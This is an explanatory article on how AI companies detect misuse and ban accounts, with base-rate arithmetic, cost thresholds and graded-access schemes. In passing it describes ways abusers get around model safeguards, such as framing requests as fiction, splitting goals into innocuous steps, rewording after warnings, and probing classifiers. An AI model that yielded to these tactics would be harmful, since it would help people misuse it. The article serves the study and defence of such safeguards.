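# Mistaken Bans and Missed Offenders: The Error Costs of Yes-or-No Misuse Enforcement in AI

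## How AI companies flag users, and why most flags for rare abuse can be wrong

Companies that offer general-purpose AI systems forbid certain uses of them, such as fraud, writing malware, planning violence and the sexual exploitation of children. Misuse enforcement means finding and stopping users who break these rules. The usual penalty in serious cases is an account ban, which ends a person's access to the service indefinitely. The companies make these decisions about very large numbers of people, most of whom they know only through what those people type and upload. As a result, they ban some people who have done nothing wrong and let some dangerous people keep their access. Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other, so disagreements over bans are largely about how much harm each kind does.

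OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both described how they enforce their rules. The descriptions are vague on some important points, but the main steps are the same.

### From detection to sanction

Suppose a user spends an evening asking ChatGPT about the entrances, cameras and guard rota of a courthouse. Software examines the conversation first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement about violence, lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the company's detection tools. A classifier is a model that scores a message, conversation or account for signs of prohibited use. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in steps before answering, which suits it to applying a written policy to a long exchange. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known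 illegal files, and a blocklist contains items, such as words or links, that the company has ruled out in advance. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, and the company can run several at once, each for one type of harm.

These tools differ greatly in certainty. A hash match shows that a file is a copy of a known one. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for material without a known hash. For fraud, hacking or violence, there is usually no catalogue of known cases to match against, and a classifier's score is only a degree of suspicion.

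Some abuse, such as automated influence operations, may not be apparent in any single exchange. To find it, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries account by account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, describes using reports from users and other parties in addition to automated methods.

If the courthouse questions score high enough, the system flags the account as possibly breaking the rules. In cases of suspected violence, OpenAI's trained reviewers read the exchange, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case for closer review.

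It is less clear whether a person looks at every flag. OpenAI says only, in its general account of moderation, that its team "may review flagged content". Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a procedure in which rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while staff audit the systems and decide edge cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, so people probably could not have read more than a small part of those cases.

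The response to a violation can be mild. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans for egregious behaviour only in "a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI's help page about account actions distinguishes a warning, which leaves the account open, from a temporary safety suspension and from permanent closure, which may follow if violations continue. OpenAI weighs the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, so some banned users are not suspected of misuse.

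When OpenAI finds a bannable offence in a violence case, it aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI makes a police referral, a voluntary report of the user to law enforcement, when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. It first investigates the case in more depth, using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

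### A verdict on a request and a verdict on a person

A company can block a reply if it judges that the reply would help someone do harm, but before banning a user it has to judge whether the account holder is using the account for harm or is going to. Judging the reply is often enough. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. The user keeps the account, so a mistake only deprives them of an answer. Judging the person is harder because most of the facts needed to do so are outside the conversation.

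The courthouse questions could come from a security consultant, a court clerk, a thriller writer or an attacker, and the wording may be the same for all four. Such questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer can serve a lawful purpose or a criminal one. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had to separate lawful from criminal uses when they built a detector of hacking misuse at the AI company Reflection AI. They treated developing a patch as always harmless and deploying a worm as always harmful. They treated network scanning and penetration testing (trial attacks on a system) as harmful only when the purpose was malicious, and a record of the conversation may well not show the purpose.

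Fiction can lead to both false flags and missed abuse. Much talk of violence is fictional, historical or political, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise when it is. But an abuser can pose as a novelist to get around safeguards. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who recasts a request for a cult indoctrination plan as help with a novel. An abuser can also split a harmful goal into innocuous requests, so a company can judge each request correctly and still misjudge the person. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies this method, called a decomposition attack.

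A company may also not know who was typing. OpenAI has a separate security restriction for accounts that someone else seems to have accessed, and it asks people who appeal a closure for the dates of any suspected intrusion. Sharing a login can itself trigger an alert, according to OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert*. The problem is larger on the API, which other businesses use to build a model into their own products, because one API account can represent many end users. Anthropic ties its API warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. Customers can send scrambled user IDs, an option in Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, so that the company can pinpoint violations more precisely. Without these IDs, a ban meant for one end user would apply to the entire business.

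OpenAI keeps its criteria for police referral flexible because a user who plans violence may never mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. Flexible criteria let reviewers act on weaker evidence, which more often points to the wrong person.

The more messages a harmless user sends, the more likely they are to be wrongly flagged. For example, if a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds for whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. A company that banned people at their first flagged message would lose its heaviest legitimate users soonest.

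### Why rare abuse produces mostly wrong flags

A false positive is a legitimate user or request that the company treats as abusive. A mistaken ban is a false positive that results in a ban. A false negative is an abusive user or request that the company treats as legitimate, and a missed offender is an abuser who escapes this way. Detectors usually produce a suspicion score, and the company applies a sanction when the score reaches a threshold it has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more abusers but also sanctions more innocent users.

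The base rate is the share of all accounts or requests that are abusive. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are actually abusive, and it is the figure that matters when deciding whether to ban an account because of a flag.

Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the detector. In a hypothetical example, a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its detector flags 95% of the abusive accounts and 0.1% of the others. Reviewers then uphold 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

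| Invented example | Abusive accounts | Legitimate accounts | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 0.01% (base rate) |
| After the detector | 9,500 | about 99,990 | 8.7% (precision) |
| After review | 8,550 | about 5,000 | about 63% (precision) |

The detector errs on only one legitimate account in a thousand, and yet more than nine flags in ten are wrong, because there are 9,999 legitimate accounts for every abusive one. Writing b for the base rate, R for the share of abusers the detector catches and F for the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags, the general formula is:

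precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

When b is very small, precision depends almost entirely on F. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would lift precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 legitimate accounts.

Review does so much better because it starts from a far smaller group, in which abuse is already 870 times as common as among all users. However, reviewers must get through some 109,500 cases, and they release 950 abusers whom the detector had found, which brings the number of missed offenders to 1,450. About 5,000 legitimate users still face a ban. That figure assumes that reviewers wrongly ban only 5% of the legitimate users they see, which may be optimistic. The detector has already flagged all of these accounts, and a reviewer who reads only the same text is likely to repeat some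 of its mistakes. Evidence that the detector did not have, such as the account's longer history, is more useful at this stage than a second reading.

### What tests of misuse detectors have found

Ordinary test results can hide how often flags are wrong when abuse is rare, because researchers fill their test sets with abuse to have something to detect. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in real use, unlike in benchmarks. They judge monitors by how much misuse each one catches at a fixed false positive rate, because a company can stop or escalate only a small fraction of benign traffic.

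The share of flags that are correct can fall sharply when harmful messages are rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for harm and fraud, on 2,332 synthetic cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. About half were harmful. On the English cases, the service flagged between 84.9% and 94.1% of harmful texts, depending on the category, and between 0% and 4.3% of harmless ones. For social engineering, meaning attempts to manipulate people into giving up money or access, 95.7% of the flags in the test were correct. Tuzhykov calculated that, at the same error rates, only 18% would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. The equivalent figure was about 35% for bullying and 36% for the recruitment of money mules, people who move stolen money for others.

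The service flagged no harmless English text in the other three categories. But each had fewer than 120 harmless cases, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate and 1% prevalence, only about one flag in five would be correct. If we are equally cautious about all six categories, precision at the same prevalence could be as low as 8% to 20%.

Tuzhykov designed the harmless cases to resemble harmful ones, so the figures are probably worse than they would be for everyday traffic. The catch rates may be too high, because language models wrote every case, and the service caught only 67.9% of the harm in a small set from a model family that Tuzhykov had held back as a check. A firm that the vendor had engaged for the study funded it, although the vendor had no control over the conclusions. These limitations don't change the arithmetic, and a base rate of 1% is still a hundred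 times the rate in the invented example.

For gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless English texts perfectly, but the service still recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones because of the thresholds it used to turn scores into actions. When Tuzhykov ran the same cases three times on the same release, 3.2% got a different decision at least once. If a ban depended on a single run, the same conduct could get one user banned but not another.

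False flags also fall unevenly on legitimate users. Alfano and colleagues built a detector that reads the numerical activity inside a language model while the model works. At a strict threshold, it flagged 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and 2.0% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. At a looser threshold, it flagged 0.56% of the sessions and 5.7% of the requests. The ratio between these rates is rough because a session and a single request are different units. Still, a security professional evidently runs a much higher risk of a false flag than an ordinary programmer, and a service's average false positive rate will not show this difference.

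In the same experiment, loosening the threshold caught more harmful requests but also produced more false flags. Kimi K3, a general language model that Alfano and colleagues used as a rival classifier, caught 57.6% of 1,000 harmful requests at the strict setting and 75.5% at the looser one, while its false flags on the harmless security requests rose from 0.13% to 2.93%. Detectors like the one they built also lose accuracy when the traffic changes. Theirs caught 68% of the harmful requests at the strict setting and 79% at the looser one, compared with 93.1% at the looser setting on harmful passages from long working sessions of the kind it was trained for.

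Older tests found worse results. In January and February 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues compared five dedicated safety filters with six general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The general models mostly did better. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of benign ones. At those rates, if 1% of all prompts were harmful, only about 37% of the prompts GPT-4 flagged would be harmful. Across all eleven systems, the false positive rate ranged from zero to 18.9%. LLM Guard, the filter with no false positives, caught almost none of the harmful questions that people asked outright. These models are long out of date, and current ones should do better.

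Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the monitors that large AI companies run in-house and knew of no public evaluation of them. The published error rates therefore come from other detectors. They can show what rates are plausible for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, but not its actual rates.

### When a ban is worth the risk of error

A ban can be justified even when precision is low. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that when the two kinds of error have different costs, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, whichever class is more probable. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount. In this example, the bank should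 refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%.

For an AI company with only two options, to ban or to do nothing, the rule takes four quantities. Let p be the probability that the account is abusive, C the cost of a mistaken ban, and H the harm an abuser would do if left alone. Let a be the share of that harm that the ban really prevents. Banning a legitimate user costs C. Banning an abuser still leaves the harm that the ban fails to prevent, (1 − a)H. Doing nothing costs H if the user is an abuser, and otherwise nothing. So:

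expected cost of a ban = (1 − p)C + p(1 − a)H

expected cost of no ban = pH

The ban is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than paH, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + aH)

The formula includes the share *a* because a ban should be credited only with the harm it prevents. A banned person may open another account or move to another service, and may already have what they came for. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the general rule with a separate cost for a correctly identified positive, and *a* enters the formula through that cost. Leaving it out assumes that closing the account prevents all the harm.

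The threshold depends heavily on how much harm bans are assumed to prevent. Suppose, again with invented values, that an abuser would do 100 times as much harm as a mistaken ban does. If bans prevented all of the abuser's harm, the threshold would be about 1%, and the company should ban all 109,490 flagged accounts in the earlier example without review, provided that each had the average 8.7% chance of being abusive. If bans prevented a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be 9.1%, and a flag alone would not justify a ban. If they prevented a hundredth, it would be 50%, and only accounts still flagged after review would exceed it. If they prevented none, it would be 100%, and no degree of suspicion could justify a ban.

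C and H must also be measured on the same scale. Elkan warns that people easily draw up cost tables whose entries are measured from different baselines and so contradict each other. Bans add another difficulty, because a mistaken ban hurts the user while missed abuse mostly hurts third parties. A company that counts only its own losses, such as a cancelled subscription or a scandal, will set a different threshold from one that counts everyone's.

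A detector's score can serve as p only if it is well calibrated, meaning that of all accounts with a score of 0.3, about 30% turn out to be abusive. A detector trained on one mixture of users will not be well calibrated on a different mixture, and Elkan derived the correction. If half of the training examples were abusive and the detector gives an account a 95% chance of abuse, the odds are 19 to 1. On a service where 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, the corrected odds are 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2%. If a company used the raw score as p and banned such accounts, nearly all of those bans would be mistaken.

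Public evidence of calibration is scarce. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, found none in 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. To produce such evidence, a company has to compare its detector's scores with the results of later, careful checks on the accounts, including a sample of accounts the detector never flagged.

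## The case for banning on suspicion

Some companies and regulators want certain users banned at the first offence. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to help commit violence. It may revoke access when it detects an attempt "to potentially plan or carry out violence", without waiting for proof. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, usually gives users strikes that expire after a year, but it permanently disables an account after a single egregious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation content. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, calls this approach "one and done". Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), which the UK communications regulator updated in November 2026, recommends that certain online services ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation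 and abuse content.

Supporters of quick and final bans cite the severity of the harm, the speed of abuse, the need to keep detection methods secret, the number of accounts involved and the hope of deterring others. The strength of these arguments depends partly on how the company came to suspect the user.

### Investigated operations and flagged accounts

Most bans that AI companies describe in public follow an investigation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that investigators review the activity to learn what the actor was doing and how, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved "to cut off access to Claude". In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) counted over 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. They say the aim is to prevent scams, hacking, covert influence operations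 and authoritarian regimes' use of AI to control people.

When a company bans an account on suspicion, it may have far more evidence than a classifier's score. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that ran a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

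The same report shows why a company might ban a whole network of accounts. In another scam, people posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money, and they used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims. An account that only translates can look harmless until investigators connect it to the others, and the fraud could continue through it if it stayed open.

Investigation does not always produce such clear evidence. OpenAI also banned a small set of accounts whose users asked about US persons, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, and drafted emails that resembled social engineering attempts. The users wrote in Chinese, worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many harmless people do each of these things. In the emails, the users presented themselves as a Hong Kong consultancy, but they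 wrote in the simplified characters typical of the mainland. The case depends on how well these clues fit together, and OpenAI says only that the accounts "likely" originated in China.

An investigation can also concern one account. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), in June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform. Such cases differ from routine enforcement in the evidence behind the ban, however many accounts are involved.

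Cases like these are a tiny part of enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Anthropic bans millions of accounts every six months for all reasons combined. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its case studies "aren't typical misuse". The case studies show that some banned users were dangerous, but they are poor evidence about accounts the company banned because of an automatic flag.

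### Severity

When the possible harm is very large, the cost rule justifies a ban even at a low probability of abuse. If an attack would do 10,000 times as much harm as a mistaken ban, and banning the attacker would prevent half of that harm, the threshold is about 0.02%.

The Oversight Board relied on severity when it upheld Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep her safe, and that the size of the audience made imminent harm more likely. However, the probability of harm was not low, since the threats were visible in the posts, the account had a long record of violations, and the journalist told the Board that the man behind the account had also stalked her offline.

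The main reply is that severity supports bans only for a few grave categories. Ofcom recommends that services ban users for child sexual exploitation and abuse content, but for illegal content in general it recommends that they "apply sanctions", which need not be bans. A usage policy also covers many lesser offences. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, but this is very weak evidence that a user is dangerous. Even the operations that companies investigate may do little damage. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks whose social media posts mostly drew little or no visible engagement. The strong evidence of deception gave OpenAI good reason to ban them, even though the harm was slight.

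The argument also requires the company to tell grave cases from ordinary ones before it acts. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, many from people who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content although they had never posted anything like it. These people chose to write in, so their accounts cannot establish an error rate. But the seriousness of an accusation does not make it more likely to be true, and it probably increases the damage a false accusation does.

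The rule can also give absurd results. If 1 account in 10,000 is abusive and banning an abuser prevents more than 9,999 times the harm that a mistaken ban causes, the company should, under the rule, ban the average user, whom nothing has flagged. This result comes partly from comparing a ban only with doing nothing. If the company can refuse the dangerous request, it should count as a benefit of the ban only the harm that refusal would not have prevented. Nimmo and colleagues found that malicious users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive capabilities from OpenAI's models. Banning those users prevents the extra harm that comes from speed, but the rest of their operation can continue.

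### Speed

An abuser who keeps access during a review can continue the abuse. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who used Claude in a series of data thefts. At an enterprise software company, the thieves were copying data in bulk within hours of getting in. In another breach, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token, a credential for software tools, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A one-day queue for human review would have been too slow to affect either attack.

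A temporary suspension would stop such an attack as quickly as a permanent ban. Speed is therefore a good reason to cut off access before a full review, but not to keep the account closed if the review clears the user. The argument is also weaker when the delay comes before anyone has noticed the abuse. In the Instagram case, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for not promptly reviewing the two threats, which it looked at only after the journalist had complained through employees she knew. Automatic bans would have protected her sooner only if Meta's systems had flagged the posts.

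Quick bans can also hit the wrong person when an abuser is using someone else's access. In one operation that Anthropic describes, an attacker spent roughly three weeks using an AI API key, the code that lets a customer's software call a model, stolen from an earlier victim. With it, the attacker broke into a French retail chain and probed other targets. Cancelling the key sooner would have stopped the attacker, but permanently banning the customer it belonged to would have harmed that victim a second time.

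### Secrecy of detection

A warning can show an abuser where the limits are. Someone warned after asking for a phishing email can reword the request until the warnings stop. A ban without warning prevents this, at least on that account.

Some abusers study enforcement in this way. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Those products were antivirus tools, not Anthropic's classifiers, but such a group could use a company's warnings for the same purpose. The operators of one influence operation that OpenAI banned in 2026 had uploaded a work report on Facebook's systems to ChatGPT. The report recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the activity of different accounts separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

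However, a ban also gives the abuser information, because someone who loses three of ten accounts can compare them with the seven that survived. If secrecy mattered most, the company would do better to leave the accounts open and watch them, but that would give the abuser the extra time that a fast ban is meant to deny. The arguments from secrecy and speed can therefore support opposite actions in the same case.

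The need for secrecy is a stronger reason for a company to withhold its detection methods than to withhold all explanation. It can tell a user which rule they broke without revealing which signal it detected. OpenAI's threat reports disclose a good deal about signals, including working hours, VPN use and the choice of Chinese characters. This suggests the company considers some disclosure safe, at least once it has closed the accounts.

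The argument also assumes that the person warned is an adversary who will adapt. A thriller writer who asked about courthouse security would learn from a warning only how to avoid being misunderstood.

### Scale

Spending five minutes reviewing each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year would take 950,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 900 people over that period. This effort would be wasted on accounts that scripts opened to send spam, because nobody loses anything of value when one is banned, and the operator can probably replace it in minutes. A mistaken ban on such an account does close to zero harm, so under the cost rule even weak evidence is enough.

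Abusers operate fake accounts in large numbers. OpenAI describes a Chinese influence effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. Those were mainly social media accounts, so they do not show what share of the accounts banned by AI companies is fake. Anthropic's published ban total does not separate fake accounts from those of real people. Anthropic receives about one appeal for every 29 bans, which is consistent with most of the banned accounts being disposable, but some wrongly banned users may not appeal.

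Even if most banned accounts are fake, the bans can still affect many real people. If 99% of the accounts Anthropic banned in that half-year had been fake, the other 1% would still have been 114,000 accounts. Some of those users would have deserved their bans, but the company could not tell which ones just from knowing that most banned accounts are fake.

Scale is a good reason to skip individual review when there is strong evidence of automation, such as thousands of accounts created in the same pattern. A company can still reserve its reviewers for accounts that show signs of a real user, such as years of payments or a long record of varied use. This takes some care, because abusers can imitate those signs, and an attacker who takes over a real account inherits them.

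### Deterrence

Knowing that one serious offence ends access might discourage people from committing one. The Oversight Board took this view of threats against journalists and human rights defenders, arguing that Meta should communicate "a robust and deterrent position". The rule can deter only people who know about it, expect the company to catch them and care about losing their account.

The user in the Instagram case kept breaking the rules even though Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Supporters of bans can reasonably cite this as a failure of milder penalties, but it was a weak test because the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, while his threats were ordinary posts. The Board thought that suspending his ability to post would have been more likely to change his behaviour. It also found that after the ban he went on posting on platforms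 that Meta does not own, though to a much smaller audience.

A rule also deters poorly when people cannot tell what it forbids or what the penalty is. According to one Meta page, a 30-day restriction on creating content could follow five strikes; according to another, it could follow ten. The Board found that the published examples of egregious violations were incomplete and hard to distinguish from merely severe ones. OpenAI acknowledges that "the line between benign and harmful uses can be subtle". If users cannot tell where that line is, a zero-tolerance rule may discourage cautious people from asking legitimate questions without deterring those who intend harm.

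Professional operators have less reason to fear a ban because they may be able to work around a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user's later status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without its help.

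A mistaken ban does less harm if the user can easily switch to another service, but abusers may be able to switch easily too, in which case a ban also prevents less harm. In the cost rule, halving both the harm from a mistaken ban and the share of harm that a ban prevents does not change the threshold. The threshold falls only if switching is easier for legitimate users than for abusers. Switching may more often be easier for abusers. A scam network that already uses several models can move its work quickly, while a business whose product relies on one company's API may need weeks to replace it.

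## The case for graded access and graded sanctions

The cost rule used so far lets a company either ban an account or leave it alone, and neither is a good response to a weak suspicion. A graded sanction is a response short of a ban, such as a warning, a rate limit, the loss of one feature or a timed suspension. A trust tier is a level of access that depends on what the company has verified about the user. With either, a company can withhold some of what a user it has doubts about might misuse and leave the rest of the account alone.

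### A third option between allowing and banning

In an invented example, an abuser whom nobody stops does 100 units of harm. Banning the abuser prevents 90 of them, and the other 10 remain because some abusers return or go elsewhere. A mistaken ban costs a legitimate user 20 units. The third option is a restriction, under which the account stays open but the company withholds its most dangerous capabilities. This prevents 70 units of an abuser's harm and costs a legitimate user 1 unit of inconvenience. If p is the probability that the account is abusive, the expected costs are:

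allow = 100p

restrict = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 30 = 1 + 29p

ban = (1 − p) × 20 + p × 10 = 20 − 10p

Restricting the account gives the lowest expected loss when p is between about 1.4% and 48.7%. Below that range the company should allow the account, and above it the company should ban it. If the company could only allow or ban, the threshold for banning would be 18.2%.

The table applies these costs to the accounts in the opening example, where 1 account in 10,000 was abusive.

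| Invented example | Probability of abuse | Allow | Restrict | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average account, no flag | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Flagged account | 8.7% | 8.7 | 3.5 | 19.1 |
| Flag upheld on review | 63% | 63 | 19.3 | 13.7 |

Banning every flagged account would do more than twice as much harm as ignoring the flags, while restricting the accounts would do less than half as much. Once reviewers have upheld a flag, a ban does the least harm. Graded enforcement therefore still includes bans but reserves them for cases with stronger evidence.

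The result depends on how much harm the restriction stops. If it prevented only 10 of the 100 units, its expected cost would be 1 + 89p, and it would have the lowest expected cost only between about 9.1% and 19.2%. Since 8.7% is just below that range, the company should leave the flagged accounts alone. The restriction could prevent this little harm if abusers can get the withheld help from another company's model or can do without it.

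The range also depends on how much legitimate users lose when they are restricted. At the lower limit of 1.4%, the company restricts 70 legitimate users for every abuser, which is reasonable only if each legitimate user loses very little. If each lost 5 units instead of 1, the range would start at 6.7%. If each lost more than about 15.6 units, restricting would never be the choice with the lowest expected loss. A company that ignores its users' losses will treat restrictions as nearly harmless and impose too many.

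The idea of a third option comes from research on pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses systems that can decline to classify a doubtful case, such as a smudged character that a person can read instead. Researchers call this the reject option. If an error costs 1 and declining costs t, the system should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is below 1 − t. In Chow's rule, declining costs the same whatever the character turns out to be, but a restriction costs 1 if the user is legitimate and 30 if the user is an abuser. The company therefore has to compare the expected costs of all three options directly.

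Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, so a company needs calibrated scores to use it. A wide middle range makes some errors harmless, because an account gets the same restriction whether its true probability is 5% or 40%. Errors near the lower limit matter more. The company must tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk there, and on a service where abuse is rare, a small error can affect many accounts. An uncorrected score can also place an account above the middle range when its true risk is below it. A company that acted on the raw 95% score in the opening section would ban an account that it should leave alone, since the corrected risk is about 0.2%.

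### Grading by the capability requested

A company can restrict a single request without deciding anything about the person who made it. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes the general approach, in which a developer lets people use an AI system, usually over the internet, without releasing it for anyone to copy. The developer can then block dangerous uses and allow safe ones, and users cannot remove the restrictions by modifying the system.

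Anthropic used a finer version of graded access in June 2026, when it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to Fable. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

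The user gets a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, although the original request may trigger the switch again if it is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can reword it. API developers have to set up the fallback themselves. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them.

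Anthropic defends this design by saying that many of the requests are dual-use and that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It says the design also let it release Fable sooner, with filters it knew were too broad. Early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken flags. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* likewise defends the very broad first biology classifier on the grounds that users could have the model while work on the filter continued.

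A mistaken fallback probably harms most people by close to the 1 unit in the invented example, but it can harm a biologist much more. Anthropic's filters catch a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and drug design, and the company advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. A restriction is hard to call mild when it removes the main reason for using the product, even though the account stays open.

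The harm that a fallback prevents depends on the gap in capability between the two models, which changes as the weaker ones improve. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. In October 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as its "most capable cyber model yet". Sending hacking requests to that model would achieve little unless it had strong safeguards.

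Visible fallbacks are also relevant to the argument from secrecy. Anthropic at first hid the set of Fable's safeguards that covered work on building advanced language models. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that visible safeguards take time to build because they have to withstand probing by users. It said invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic then decided that hiding the safeguards had been "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallbacks visible.

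Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing and disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. In biology, distillation and language-model development, it charges for a request even if the classifier blocks it before any answer appears. It chose these categories because its false positive rates are lowest there. A legitimate user whom the classifier wrongly blocks still pays for the request, but a ban would harm them far more.

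### Grading by identity

An AI company that knows who its users are can give professionals help that it refuses to strangers. Banks have long had to check who their customers are, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC). In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power, so that governments could find out who was training the most advanced AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic now use KYC checks on people who want to use a finished model for sensitive work.

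OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the software or break into it, and restrictions meant to stop attackers had hindered people making repairs. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. OpenAI wanted "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

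The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has had two levels, Blue and Red, since August 2026. Anthropic's equivalent had one level until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches |
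| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, developing exploits and other offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

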